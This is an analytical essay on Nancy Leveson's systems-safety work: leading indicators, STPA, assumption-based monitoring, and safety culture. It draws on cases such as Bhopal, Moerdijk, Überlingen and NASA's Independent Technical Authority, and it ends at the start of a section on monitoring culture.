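# Nancy Leveson on leading indicators, safety culture and safety management

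## Why does Leveson think major accidents give warning?

Nancy Leveson is a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies why complex engineered systems have accidents and how to prevent them. She wrote *Safeware* (1995) and *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), and she helped certify TCAS II, the device that tells airline pilots how to avoid a midair collision. *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016), an essay on her field, credits her with emphasizing that safety is a characteristic of whole systems and that accidents have organizational and social causes as well as technical ones.

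Some of Leveson's work is about leading indicators, which are signs that people can monitor to notice rising risk before an accident. (A lagging indicator, such as a count of past injuries, records harm already done.) In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, Leveson (2015) starts from the claim that there are always warning signs before a major accident, though people may recognize them only afterwards. She bases this claim on her account of what an accident is.

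### Safety as a control problem

Leveson uses "accident" and "loss" interchangeably to mean an unplanned event that harms something people value. In *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World*, Leveson (2019) includes property damage, pollution and failed missions as well as deaths and injuries. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions in the environment are bad enough. Two aircraft that have come too close together are in a hazardous state even if they pass without touching. A safety constraint is a limit that keeps the system out of hazardous states. For example, aircraft must keep a minimum separation, and a highly reactive chemical must stay below a maximum temperature.

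Leveson calls the people, organizations and devices that enforce these constraints the safety control structure. At the Macondo oil well, which blew out under the Deepwater Horizon rig in 2010, it included the mud logger (who examines the drilling fluid to keep a record of the borehole), the cementer (who seals the well), the local managers and the government regulator. Each controller sends commands downward, receives feedback and relies on a model of the process, meaning a set of beliefs about what state the process is in. A controller whose model is wrong can do something dangerous for sensible reasons. Before the explosion at the Texas City refinery, the operators thought that the liquid in one unit was below its threshold. The tank had no sensors above its maximum fill level, so the operators could not tell from their instruments that they were wrong.

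Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), built these ideas into a model of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP a loss results from inadequate control over the system's behavior. A broken part is one way for control to become inadequate, and there are many others. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the method of hazard analysis that goes with the model. The analysts name the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, look for control actions that could be unsafe, and then work out scenarios in which those actions would occur. An action can be unsafe in four ways:

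- Nobody takes it when safety requires it, as when an operator leaves the intake valve of a full tank open.
- Somebody takes it when it is dangerous, as when a crew removes the drilling mud from a well before sealing it.
- It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order. At Bhopal the operators left a reported leak until after their tea break.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long, as when a pilot keeps climbing past the target altitude.

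None of the four requires a component to fail, which is why Leveson separates safety from reliability. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but a system made entirely of reliable components can still explode. Leveson illustrates this in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) with the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warmed it with ethylbenzene, a liquid hydrocarbon. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst pellets, which everyone involved had thought impossible, and the reaction produced gas. An automatic system then closed the path to the flare to keep liquid out of it, as it was designed to, but this also trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices and the reactor burst.

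Up to that moment, Leveson points out, every protective device had worked as designed. A more reliable shutoff would still have trapped the gas. Software causes losses in much the same way, since it usually does exactly what its developers intended. The Mars Polar Lander's landing software treated noise from the leg sensors as touchdown and switched off the descent engines too early. Monitoring for rising failure rates would have given little warning of either accident.

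### Migration toward the boundary

Leveson takes her reason for expecting a warning from Jens Rasmussen, who spent decades studying industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured work as movement within a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. Instructions never settle every detail, so people constantly try small variations in how they work. Rasmussen compared these variations to the random motion of gas molecules. Without pressure they would have no overall direction, but managers push to lower costs and workers find ways to use less effort. Both pressures move the work away from the first two boundaries and so toward the safety boundary.

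People inside the organization may not notice, partly because engineers protect hazardous systems with several redundant defenses, and a breach of one has no immediate visible effect while the others hold. Rasmussen argued that under cost pressure these defenses are likely to decay together. How close anyone is to danger then depends on what people in other departments have done to the other defenses. His example was the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. The people responsible for vessel design, cargo, passengers, scheduling and operations had each cut costs in ways that made sense locally, and no one was in a position to see the combined effect. Rasmussen also thought the final trigger mattered little, because if some precaution had removed it, another ordinary variation in somebody's behavior would very likely have set off the accident later.

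Leveson describes this migration as the control structure gradually enforcing the safety constraints less well. In *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*, she and Cutcher-Gershenfeld observe that an accident rarely follows soon after a cut in safety work. This delay speeds up the migration, because managers conclude that the cut did no harm and the pressure to make the next one grows. They were writing about NASA's Space Shuttle program, whose budget had lost 40% of its purchasing power over a decade.

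Every program of leading indicators depends on something like this being true, because there would be nothing to detect before an accident caused by sudden coincidence. If major accidents come from slow change, somebody has time, perhaps years, to notice it and intervene. Leveson herself states the claim conditionally and calls it a belief.

The support for this view is mostly case history. Rasmussen cited court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl. He read them as evidence of systematic migration under competitive pressure, not a coincidence of independent failures. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* also reproduces the drift he described, using a simulation of a variety of scenarios. So the mechanism is coherent, but we can't learn from a simulation how common it is in real organizations.

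### Bhopal

Leveson's main example is the 1984 release of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical, from Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India. She says almost everything that contributed to the disaster was in place before the event that triggered it.

The plant was losing money, and Union Carbide ordered cost reductions without considering how they might conflict with safety. Staff ignored the operating manual's rule never to fill the tanks more than half full, and neglected the safety equipment it required for dangerous jobs. Maintenance, training and oversight declined, and critical posts stayed empty for the shift when someone called in sick. Valves leaked, and gauges were often inaccurate or out of order.

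The manual also required a refrigeration unit to keep the chemical at a safe temperature. The plant switched the unit off, most likely to save money. The warmer tanks would have kept setting off the high-temperature alarm, so the plant raised the alarm's threshold. This is a particularly clear case of migration, because switching off the unit removed a defense and also led the plant to weaken the alarm that would have shown the defense was missing.

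Two years before the disaster, auditors reported that many safety devices, including alarms, the flare tower and the gas scrubber, were inoperable or inadequate. They also described most of the practices that later led directly to the release, such as cleaning filters without first inserting the plates that seal off a pipe. Union Carbide did not make sure the deficiencies were corrected. A year before the disaster, a similar accident at the plant killed one person, and operations continued as before.

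Leveson concludes that in a plant in this condition something was bound to set off an accident. That is a strong claim to make in hindsight, but the audit is good evidence for her more modest claim that the accident gave warning, since the auditors wrote it without knowing what would happen. The audit also makes Bhopal a weak argument for better detection, because people had already detected the problem and the company failed to act. Leveson draws the same lesson and insists that indicators are useless without a management process that responds to them. She also acknowledges that the signs are not always as clear as they were at Bhopal.

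### Why general indicators disappointed

The petrochemical industry has spent decades looking for a few measures that any plant can use to detect drift toward an accident. Candidates include maintenance backlogs, minor leaks and spills, equipment failure rates, and surveys of what employees believe about safety. Leveson thinks this work has achieved little, and she suggests that effective industry-wide indicators may not exist.

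One reason is that many companies were measuring the wrong kind of safety. Personal safety concerns injuries to individual workers, while process safety (elsewhere called system safety) concerns keeping dangerous materials and energy under control. Leveson cites the British investigation of major incidents at BP's Grangemouth complex, which suggested in 2003 that industries may have a false sense of safety because they concentrate on personal injury rates. A site can reduce falls and cuts year after year while its alarms and relief systems decay, so its injury rate can improve even as the risk of an explosion grows. The trade magazine Control reports that Leveson blamed industry's poor record in preventing accidents on a "pervasive confusion" between the two kinds of safety.

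The Grangemouth investigators also recommended that companies monitor process safety directly, and a series of industry guides followed. Leveson objects that most of these guides assume accidents are chains of component failures, which leaves out accidents like Moerdijk. They also use estimates of likelihood to decide which failures get an indicator, so they leave out whatever somebody has judged improbable, often on thin evidence. She thinks the attitude surveys assume that most accidents come from employees misbehaving.

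Leveson goes further in her most recent statement, writing that leaks would not have revealed the increasing risk in the major process accidents of the past few decades. She gives no count of accidents to support this, and the claim is probably too sweeping, since her own list of what was wrong at Bhopal includes leaking valves. Moerdijk fits the claim better, because the danger there lay in a reaction that nobody was looking for.

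Rasmussen had already given a more basic reason for doubting general measures. He argued that the control of a hazard cannot be studied at a general level across systems, because it depends on the particular process, the people who control it and what they know. For example, two plants could have the same maintenance backlog even though the overdue jobs are mostly painting in one and include the refrigeration unit in the other.

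Collecting more metrics does not obviously help. According to Leveson, the shuttle program was collecting 600 metrics a month right before the loss of Columbia in 2003, and none was useful in predicting the loss or revealing the program's migration toward it. But Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld report that NASA kept its safety data in multiple databases, with no convenient way to combine them for a decision, so good indicators might have gone unnoticed. The case is therefore strong evidence against gathering data in the hope that something will turn up, but weaker evidence against general indicators. Leveson grants that some general indicators may be useful, and many practitioners still rely on them. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' Loss Prevention Bulletin (2020), for instance, recommends using leading and lagging indicators together.

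### Hindsight and selection

Insulating foam had been breaking off the shuttle for 20 years before a piece fatally damaged Columbia's wing. Engineers had tried to fix the problem, but every attempt had failed. It was one of thousands of known problems that NASA had formally accepted, with 3,222 of the shuttle's critical items flying under waivers. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld say that it is easy to see the foam as critical after the accident but was much harder before.

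A National Academy of Engineering committee raised the same worry about warning programs in general in *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), a decade before Leveson's paper. The committee noted that people who know about an accident tend to believe that observers should have seen it coming, which makes detection look simpler than it is. If an organization sets its reporting threshold too low, false alarms swamp the system and staff stop valuing it, but if it sets the threshold too high, it misses the events that matter.

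Selection is a separate problem, and a more serious one for the claim about migration. Leveson and Rasmussen study accidents and look back for signs, which can show that most accidents had signs. But anyone deciding whether to shut down a plant needs to know how often the signs lead to an accident. Suppose that two out of 1,000 plants have a major accident in some decade, and that both had neglected maintenance and ignored audits. If 400 of the other plants had done the same, a plant with these signs had a 2 in 402 chance of a major accident, or about half of one percent. If only eight others had, the chance was 2 in 10. An investigator who studies only the two plants that had accidents can't tell which of these is the case.

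The Academy's committee described a partial remedy, collecting near misses as well as accidents and estimating the probability of an accident given each kind of precursor. Leveson does not do this because she distrusts such estimates for complex systems that involve software and people. But Leveson (2013), in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Leading Indicators in the Petrochemical Industry*, concedes that there are always many signals that do not presage an accident, and says that telling people to be mindful of "weak signals" is asking for the impossible.

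Leveson replies that an organization should decide in advance what to look for, based on the assumptions its system's safety depends on. This answers the hindsight problem well, because signs chosen beforehand can't have been picked out only because an accident followed. It answers the selection problem less directly, by treating a sign as evidence that an assumption has failed rather than as a forecast of an accident. When an assumption fails, the reasons for thinking the system safe no longer hold, and in her view that calls for action however likely an accident is that year. But this makes her claim about migration hard to test, because a plant that shows the signs without having an accident may be safe or may have one later.

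Before the explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant, scientists had established that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but its composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests. Leveson reports that the change had already led to similar incidents at other Shell installations, where special conditions prevented an explosion. Anyone counting how often warning signs were followed by accidents would have to class those incidents as false alarms, even though the belief that a runaway reaction was impossible was already false. Knowing that would have helped the operators at Moerdijk a great deal. However, Leveson suggested checking the catalyst as a leading indicator only after the reactor had exploded, and the case does not show how many other small changes Shell would have had to investigate to find that one.

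## How does her method turn assumptions into warning signs?

To catch the change in the catalyst at Moerdijk, Shell would have needed a written record that the reactor's safety depended on the catalyst not reacting, and someone whose job was to check that it still didn't react. Leveson's 2015 paper gives a procedure for writing such records for a whole system.

The idea comes from assumption-based planning, which the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, developed in the late 1980s to help the US Army plan for the medium and long term. James Dewar described it in a 2002 book. Leveson borrows some of its terms and adds a hazard analysis to identify the assumptions. Analysts can go through each safeguard in a design and ask what has to be true for it to work.

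### The steps

Her main example is TCAS, the collision-avoidance device she helped certify. It picks up signals from the transponders of nearby aircraft (radio devices that report altitude, among other things) and works out how far away they are. It can then issue a traffic advisory, which shows the pilot where another aircraft is, or a resolution advisory, which tells the pilot how to climb or descend to avoid it. The procedure runs as follows:

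1. The analysts identify the hazards. One of the six for TCAS is that it contributes to the pilot losing control of the aircraft.
2. They derive safety constraints from each hazard. This one implies, among other things, that TCAS must not disrupt the pilot during critical phases of flight.
3. They model the safety control structure and give each controller its responsibilities. For TCAS it includes the pilots, the air traffic controllers on the ground and the airline's operations center, which trains the pilots.
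4. They run STPA on this structure. In one of the resulting scenarios, TCAS distracts the pilot with a resolution advisory during takeoff.
5. They eliminate the cause or design a control for it, and record what the control assumes. The TCAS designers let pilots turn off resolution advisories while keeping traffic advisories. This is safe only if pilots use the option just for takeoff and for final approach to parallel runways.
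6. They judge whether each assumption is vulnerable, meaning that it could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. This one is, because people often come to use automation in ways its designers did not intend.
7. They choose shaping actions, hedging actions and signposts to protect the vulnerable assumptions.
8. They write leading indicators to show when an assumption is failing or becoming weaker.

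Step 5 makes the process repeat. The option to turn off advisories removed one danger but created another, because a pilot might leave them off. The analysts therefore have to examine the new control too.

A shaping action in step 7 keeps an assumption true. For example, an interlock can force two events to happen in the right order, and a desiccant can keep a tank dry to prevent corrosion. A hedging action, such as an automatic shutdown system, prepares for the assumption to fail. A signpost is a foreseen change, such as new construction at a plant, that triggers a planned review. The boundaries are not sharp. Leveson counts an evacuation plan as a shaping action, though it looks more like a hedge. The label matters little as long as somebody has considered both how to keep the assumption true and what to do if it fails.

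Each indicator in step 8 has four fields: the assumption, how to check it, when to check it, and what to do if it no longer holds. Leveson wants people to decide on the action beforehand because they tend to explain away a warning that is stressful or gets in the way of other goals.

### Two numbers from TCAS

Some of the assumptions behind TCAS are easy to find because they contain numbers. The designers assumed that commercial aircraft fly at up to 600 knots, so they required TCAS to work when two aircraft approach each other head-on at a combined speed of up to 1,200 knots, or a nautical mile every three seconds. If a new airliner could fly at 700 knots, its combined speed with an older one could reach 1,300, and the engineers would have to revisit every design decision that relied on the 1,200-knot limit.

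The designers also required TCAS to work in traffic of up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, or about 24 aircraft within a radius of 5 nautical miles. They assumed that traffic might reach this density by 1990 and would not exceed it for the next 20 years. The assumption therefore only covered traffic until about 2010, but in 2015 Leveson still described TCAS as required on most commercial aircraft.

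An indicator for traffic density might look like this. It is an illustration, with an invented schedule and an invented threshold of 20 aircraft:

- Assumption: traffic density stays at or below 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile wherever TCAS operates.
- How to check it: an analyst at the air traffic authority uses radar records to find the largest number of aircraft within 5 nautical miles of any point.
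- When to check it: every month around the busiest airports, and before any change that lets aircraft fly closer together.
- Action: at 20 aircraft, engineers begin recalculating TCAS's safety parameters for denser traffic. At 24, controllers also limit the flow into the area until the engineers have finished.

The lower threshold is needed because a count of 24 would reveal the problem only when the assumption was about to fail. Reaching either threshold is a sign that the calculations behind TCAS are about to stop applying to the airspace where it is used, not a prediction of a collision.

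### Überlingen

In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, in Germany. The designers of TCAS had foreseen that its advice might conflict with an instruction from the ground. They had no practical way to send the advisories to the ground automatically, so they decided that the pilot would always follow TCAS immediately while the co-pilot told the controller by radio. Airlines were to train their crews to do this. In Leveson's account, three assumptions about the control structure failed:

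- Two controllers would be on duty on the ground. The Swiss center handling the aircraft had been breaking this rule at night for some time.
- Pilots would follow TCAS when it conflicted with the controller. Nobody knows whether crews had broken this rule before, because nobody had checked.
- The airline would train its pilots to follow TCAS. It had not done so for a long time, and either nobody had the job of making sure or nobody was doing it.

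Maintenance work had also disabled the controller's audible conflict alert, and the controller did not know.

This is a better case for the method than Bhopal, where auditors had already reported the problems. Checking the night roster and the airline's training program would have revealed two false assumptions well before the collision. Leveson identified them afterwards, and she does not say how many other centers left one controller alone at night without a collision. But the two assumptions about pilots follow directly from the designers' plan for handling conflicts, so an analyst could have listed them in advance.

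### Vulnerability instead of likelihood

Risk assessments usually combine how severe an event would be with how likely it is. Leveson objects that engineers often estimate the likelihood at the start of a project, before anyone has worked out how the hazard could arise, and then drop hazards that seem improbable. She says she has helped investigate many accidents in which engineers had dismissed the hazard this way and the system had no protection against it.

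She would have them ask instead whether an assumption could fail, and how. She expects this to reduce several biases. People tend to conclude that something won't happen if they can't think of a way it could, and they often stop searching for causes once they have found one. They also find sudden, dramatic causes easier to imagine than slow ones, which is a serious problem if organizations do migrate toward accidents. A list of STPA scenarios should help with all of these biases, because it gives people causes they would not have thought of.

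Judging plausibility instead of probability should help less with confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. An engineer who wants to approve a design can call a failure implausible as easily as improbable, and Leveson offers no experiment that compares the two kinds of judgment. Moerdijk is a difficult case for her because the people involved had called the reaction impossible, so asking whether that assumption could fail might not have put it on the list. Her partial answer is that vulnerability can change, and that an indicator should show when something "impossible" has happened.

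Her example of a bad estimate is the lithium-ion battery on the Boeing 787. The assumed rate was one event per 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000 hours, nearly 400 times that rate. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a practical guide to her method, adds that an environmental control system was supposed to clear the smoke from a battery malfunction by opening and closing valves. But the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered this system, so the valves could not move. This matters more for her argument than the bad estimate, because finding the problem required asking whether the smoke removal would still have power when it was needed, which a better estimate of how often batteries fail would not have revealed.

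Leveson also doubts calculated accident probabilities in general. Different groups assessing the same system have sometimes calculated very different accident frequencies. There is little evidence that the methods are accurate for complex systems that include software and people, and software errors and management decisions do not occur at random with a stable frequency. She cites a 1993 report by Robert Follensbee on five airliner accidents and one near accident, each with a calculated probability of one in a billion or less.

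### The case for probabilities

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often each chain of failures will occur. Leveson names Elisabeth Paté-Cornell as a leading proponent of using it to analyze warning signs, and the National Academy of Engineering's committee also favored estimating how often precursors lead to accidents.

Some of Leveson's evidence is open to good objections. Follensbee's accidents are less damning than they look, because very improbable events do occur if there are enough chances for them. Suppose an airliner has 100 possible catastrophic failures, each with a true probability of one in a billion per flight hour, and the world's fleet flies 10 million hours a year. The fleet will then have about one such accident a year, and each time an investigator will find that the calculated probability was one in a billion. Showing that the estimates are too low would require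 counting the accidents and comparing them with the number expected.

If the true rate of 787 battery failures had been the estimated one per 10 million hours, and the failures were independent, the chance of two or more in 52,000 hours would have been about 1 in 74,000. Two failures were therefore enough to show that the estimate was almost certainly wrong. If the engineers had only called a battery failure "possible", without giving a number, they could not have learned from the same two events whether they had misjudged the risk.

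The most important argument for probabilities is that they also help people decide what to do first. Leveson accepts that such estimates are not very controversial when a system closely resembles past ones and there is enough data. She objects most strongly to using them for new designs, software and human behavior.

### If everything possible counts, what comes first?

Leveson concedes that plausibility can reasonably be seen as a proxy for likelihood. She argues that it is less prone to error, because people only have to choose between "possible" and "impossible" rather than pick a number or a vague category such as "remote".

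However, she does not quite keep to two categories. She says a meteorite hitting an aircraft is implausible enough to treat as impossible, since it has never happened and nothing has changed to make it more likely. This is a sensible judgment about likelihood, so her threshold is some very low probability rather than zero, and analysts could disagree about where it lies.

This leaves a long list of assumptions, and Leveson would rank the indicators by the severity of the hazards they relate to. That ranking helps to separate a delayed flight from a crash, but it is less useful within a safety-critical system. Nearly all of the TCAS hazards could end in the loss of an aircraft, so most of the assumptions would share the top rank.

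She also answers that most checks take little effort, so the ranking can be rough. Design can enforce many of the assumptions. Others need checking only when a signpost appears, and where a procedure enforces a whole group of constraints, an occasional audit of the procedure may be enough. When she applied an early version of the method to NASA's safety organization, she identified 250 potential risks, most of which did not need continual assessment.

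I would expect this to work well for the roster at Überlingen.

Checking a roster takes minutes, but retesting a catalyst or recalculating the safety parameters of TCAS takes far longer. A company that can do only a few of these longer checks a year will probably choose them partly by likelihood, whether or not anyone estimates it as a number. So Leveson's rule is more useful for deciding which assumptions must stay on the list than for deciding which to check first.

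The 2018 handbook comes somewhat closer to this position. Leveson and Thomas drop the separate step for rating vulnerability, and they let readers assign likelihoods but report better results from expert judgment without numbers. They also list where to look for assumptions, including quantities in the system's goals, features of the design and its known limitations. They keep the 2015 definition of a signpost as a point where the controls may need to change, and add that reaching one triggers a check of the assumptions.

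### Trials

The TCAS example shows that engineers can write down the assumptions behind a complex system. Leveson did this for TCAS in her spare time over a few months. The example is weaker evidence that STPA can identify those assumptions, because most of them came from an unusually thorough fault tree analysis (a method that works backward from an accident to its possible causes) done before STPA existed. Leveson and Thomas say STPA would have found all the same scenarios and many more.

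Ioannis Dokas and colleagues tested a related method called EWaSAP (Early Warning Sign Analysis based on STPA). It adds steps to STPA in which analysts decide what data would reveal each flaw, what sensor or person could detect it, and whom to warn. Dokas describes the trial in the Irish EPA's *Supporting the Concept of Early Warning Analysis* (2014). The team studied the chlorination process at a Cork water treatment plant serving 120,000 people. The hazard was that the process would fail to disinfect the water.

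The analysis produced 43 warning signs. Some were physical, such as soil on the chlorine sensor, and others concerned people and paperwork, such as a missing calibration certificate or an inexperienced installer. Six were already in the plant's formal safety management system. Management chose 14 of the other 37 to add, based on their potential impact on the treatment process.

The manager and staff accepted all 43 as valid because they were already using them tacitly in their everyday work, including the 14 "new" ones. The trial therefore shows that the method can record experienced workers' knowledge, which is valuable when those workers leave or are off duty. We don't know from the trial whether the method also finds dangers they would have missed. Nor do we know whether the 14 additions made the water safer, because the team didn't predict or count any accidents.

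Later work has mostly been in aviation. Airlines can record more than 1,000 parameters per flight. Scarinci's thesis *Monitoring safety during airline operations* (2017), which Leveson supervised, proposed using these data to check safety assumptions. Thomas and Malmquist give an example in *A Systems Engineering Approach to Safety Performance Indicators and Accident Causality*. Each pilot has a flight director, a display that shows how to steer. If one stays on when the other is off, the pilot flying may wrongly believe that the automatic throttle is holding the aircraft's speed, and pitch up when the aircraft is already too slow. The assumption is that the crew will switch off both together, and a computer can check this by comparing the two settings in the flight data. This supports Leveson's claim that checks can be cheap. Thomas and Malmquist also report that the method was quick and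 identified incidents that nobody had reported, but they do not say how many.

Braganza and Hirsch (2025), in *Introducing STAMP-Based Leading Indicators of Organizational Safety Risk to an Airline*, describe a program in which an airline's Safety Review Board regularly looks at four indicators: whether operational safety constraints are effective, whether employees report concerns, whether executives have enough expertise, and whether the airline completes safety actions on time. Braganza and Hirsch say that the program has influenced the airline's strategic safety objectives, but they published only fictitious data and no safety outcomes. The indicators are general enough that any airline could use them, and the measures of expertise include years of experience and level of education, which may be weak evidence of whether an executive will make a good decision about safety. To keep the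 program simple enough to adopt, the airline gave up some of the specificity that Leveson considers the method's main advantage.

El Badaoui, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing a Novel Systems Thinking approach inspired by STPA*, criticize Leveson's method for not specifying a metric for every assumption or a way to monitor them continuously. They also think EWaSAP produces too many signs to manage easily. Their alternative, which they demonstrate on British road safety, names a supervisor for each indicator. For example, ambulance services assume that seriously injured patients will go directly to a major trauma center within the required time. A trauma coordinator would monitor how long transfers between hospitals take, and one response to a problem would be to call in an air ambulance. The example specifies who should act but not the threshold for acting, and the researchers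 have not yet shown that the approach reduces deaths.

The Irish project also produced some evidence on whether people keep checking. Its team built a separate online system for reporting early warnings and tried it at a plant in County Limerick. According to the EPA report, people used it less and less. Some worried that it would give them too much data, or that a court might use the records after an outbreak. Users suggested rewarding people for timely reports.

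## What must an organization have in order to act on a warning?

The staff at the plant in County Limerick gradually stopped using their channel for reporting early warnings. At Bhopal, the auditors did report warnings, but the company failed to act on them. A warning often implies a delay, an expense or an earlier mistake, so the people who receive it have reasons to doubt it.

Leveson wants an action plan written in advance and a named owner for each indicator. She also wants people outside the project to do the monitoring, because the project's own staff are under pressure to meet its schedule and budget. But an outside monitor can only report that an assumption has failed, so somebody with authority over the project still has to believe the report and stop the work.

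Leveson, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety Management System for Health Information Technology (HIT)*, describe the kind of organization that would act on a warning. They wrote for the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which provides healthcare to US military veterans. A safety management system, as they define it, allocates responsibility, authority and accountability for safety. Its three parts are a safety culture, a control structure that assigns the responsibilities, and a safety information system.

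### Culture as a way of deciding

Leveson's definition of safety culture comes from Edgar Schein, who studied organizational culture. She defines it as the values and assumptions that an organization or industry uses to make safety-related decisions. By this definition, a hospital where everyone cares a great deal about safety can still have a poor safety culture if their assumptions about how to achieve safety are wrong.

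Hospital managers who assume that a reliable system is a safe one might spend their safety budget on making sure that every prescription reaches the pharmacist exactly as the doctor wrote it, while the software reliably hides the field that records the patient's allergy. Another bad assumption is that a hospital protects itself by limiting investigations whose results could end up in court. Leveson and colleagues think that limiting them leads to more harm and eventually to more liability. Some users in Limerick also worried that their records could end up in court.

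The first step toward a better culture is a written safety philosophy. In it, senior managers set out the principles they want people to use in decisions, especially when goals conflict. They keep it to five to seven principles so that people remember them. Examples include rewarding openness about safety and investigating accidents to find flaws in the system instead of someone to punish.

One of the sample statements is that preventing harm is good business in the long run. That may be true, but it doesn't help a manager who has to choose this week between a deadline and a test. Leveson and colleagues acknowledge that such short-term conflicts occur, and say elsewhere that employees need to feel they will be supported if they put safety first. That would be a more useful statement to include.

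Employees soon notice if managers don't follow the philosophy themselves. When the Columbia Accident Investigation Board began its work, NASA officials described a culture in which any employee could stop an operation at "the mere glimmer of a problem", but the board found something quite different. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) report in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that before the accident NASA had given its shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down to the deadline for launching a major part of the space station.

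### Who is responsible, and what they can find out

Leveson and colleagues say that accidents in most industries share three organizational flaws. Responsibility for safety is vague or spread across many people, the safety staff are in the wrong part of the organization, and information flows poorly. They reject the slogan that everyone is responsible for safety because in practice it leaves nobody responsible.

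Leveson recommends that one person have overall responsibility for safety and report directly to the head of the organization. If a warning has to go up a chain of command, someone may lose or soften it, usually because of schedule or budget pressure. She also opposes leaving safety decisions to lower levels, where people know their own part of the work in detail but can't see how a decision will affect other parts. This was the problem in the Zeebrugge ferry accident.

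The chief executive, or in this case a deputy undersecretary, makes the final trade-offs between safety and other goals, not the safety head. The arrangement therefore makes it harder for the top official to say they didn't know, but it can't make them act. Leveson and colleagues rely for that partly on outside oversight from Congress and the department's inspector general.

The safety information system holds the records all these people need, including the known hazards, what anyone did about them, and the assumptions behind the design. Leveson and colleagues say that only top management's commitment matters more for reducing losses. They cite a 1982 study of six firms, which is weak support for such a general ranking. Their own account of the VHA's decision-support software is better evidence that the information system matters.

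This software gives doctors alerts and recommendations based on about 4,000 rules, which three or four people maintain. The VHA carefully records why it approves each rule, but staff can't retrieve the explanation once the rule is in use. The logs of how the rules behave disappear after 30 days. Investigators who trace harm to a rule have no regular way to tell the people who maintain it. Nobody the researchers asked could remember an official investigation that had found a flaw in a rule, although users had reported many.

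A program of leading indicators could hardly work here, because when a medical guideline changes, the team can't look up which rules assumed the old one, and often no clinician is responsible for noticing the change. Most of the remedies take little work, such as linking each rule to its explanation and giving it an owner. People who report problems should also be told that their report was received and what came of it, because otherwise they stop reporting.

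### When nothing goes wrong

Leveson and colleagues warn that people lower their estimate of a risk as time passes without a loss, though the risk has probably not fallen. They then shift their priorities toward other goals. Leveson (2026) goes further in *Safety-III*, saying that most major accidents result from the overconfidence that success brings.

A period without accidents is usually only weak evidence of safety. Suppose an operation has a 1 in 100 chance of disaster each time. The chance of completing it 50 times in a row without one is still about 61%. If the risk were only 1 in 1,000, that chance would be about 95%. Fifty successes should therefore make a manager somewhat more confident that the lower figure is right, but they are far from ruling out the higher one. This calculation also assumes that the operation stays the same. If the manager responds to the successes by cutting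 maintenance, they are evidence only about the operation before the cuts.

Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005), in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, simulated how risk could build up at NASA. System dynamics is a way of modeling how quantities such as budget, workload and confidence raise or lower one another over time. In their first, simple model, successful launches raised expectations, which increased the pressure to launch more. Budget cuts and growing complacency reduced the safety effort, and risk rose unnoticed. They concluded that a program needs the closest safety examination when it seems most successful. The simulation shows that these few pressures are enough to produce a long, unnoticed rise in risk, but it can't show that complacency caused the loss of Columbia, because the researchers had built complacency into the model.

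### NASA's Independent Technical Authority

The Columbia accident investigators called for a technical authority, independent of the shuttle program, that would control the technical requirements and any waivers to them. NASA then created the Independent Technical Authority (ITA).

Dulac and colleagues had by then built a larger model of safety decisions in the shuttle program, using accident reports, interviews and Leveson's long experience with NASA. In one simulation they varied how much work NASA gave to contractors. Risk changed little until NASA could no longer oversee the contractors and integrate their work, then rose steeply. In another they represented the ITA by assuming better reporting, better safety reviews and more power for the people making safety decisions. These changes greatly improved the program's ability to reduce risk. But they had assumed that the ITA would work as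 NASA intended, so the result shows only that a successful ITA would be worth having.

NASA then asked them for ways to measure whether it was succeeding. They analyzed the ITA with the same steps that engineers use for a machine. The hazard was poor engineering and management decision-making that leads to an accident. From this they derived requirements, for example that highly qualified experts make the safety-related technical decisions and that engineers have a way to raise concerns and get them resolved. They drew the control structure and traced each requirement to the people who had to meet it, which already revealed some gaps and some overlapping responsibilities. They then considered four ways in which the ITA could fail:

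- It approves an unsafe decision.
- It blocks a safe decision. Too much caution would hold back NASA's work and cost the ITA its support.
- It takes too long to decide.
- It makes a good decision that has too little effect on what NASA builds and flies.

Applying these to each part of the organization produced specific scenarios. Technical standards might weaken under outside pressure. Waivers might become routine, as they had on the shuttle. Reviews might become so slow that engineers find ways to bypass the ITA.

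The last scenario shows how an organizational problem can yield a leading indicator. The ITA can only protect the shuttle if engineers bring their decisions to it, and Leveson treats a rising review time as a sign that this assumption is becoming vulnerable. Suppose reviews used to take two weeks and now take five, while a typical project can wait six. Engineers may not have bypassed any reviews yet, but NASA would have good reason to add reviewers now. A falling review time is harder to interpret, since the reviewers may have become more efficient or may have stopped reading carefully. Someone would have to check a sample of reviews to find out.

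The full analysis listed 250 risks, most of which seemed important. Dulac and colleagues sorted them into immediate and substantial concerns, longer-term concerns, and those NASA's standard processes could handle without a special assessment. To choose among the risks that remained, they extended their simulation to nine connected parts, including staffing, maintenance, launch rate and the ITA. They looked for the risks that would best reflect the current level of danger and reveal an increase early enough to prevent a loss.

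This partly answers the question of what to check first, because it ranks indicators by how early and how clearly they would show trouble. However, the ranking is reliable only if the model is accurate. The team tested whether each part of the model behaved sensibly, for instance whether safety spending stayed constant when there was no pressure to change it. Such tests can reveal mistakes in the model's logic, but they can't establish that the chosen indicators would have given warning in the real organization.

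### Monitoring a culture

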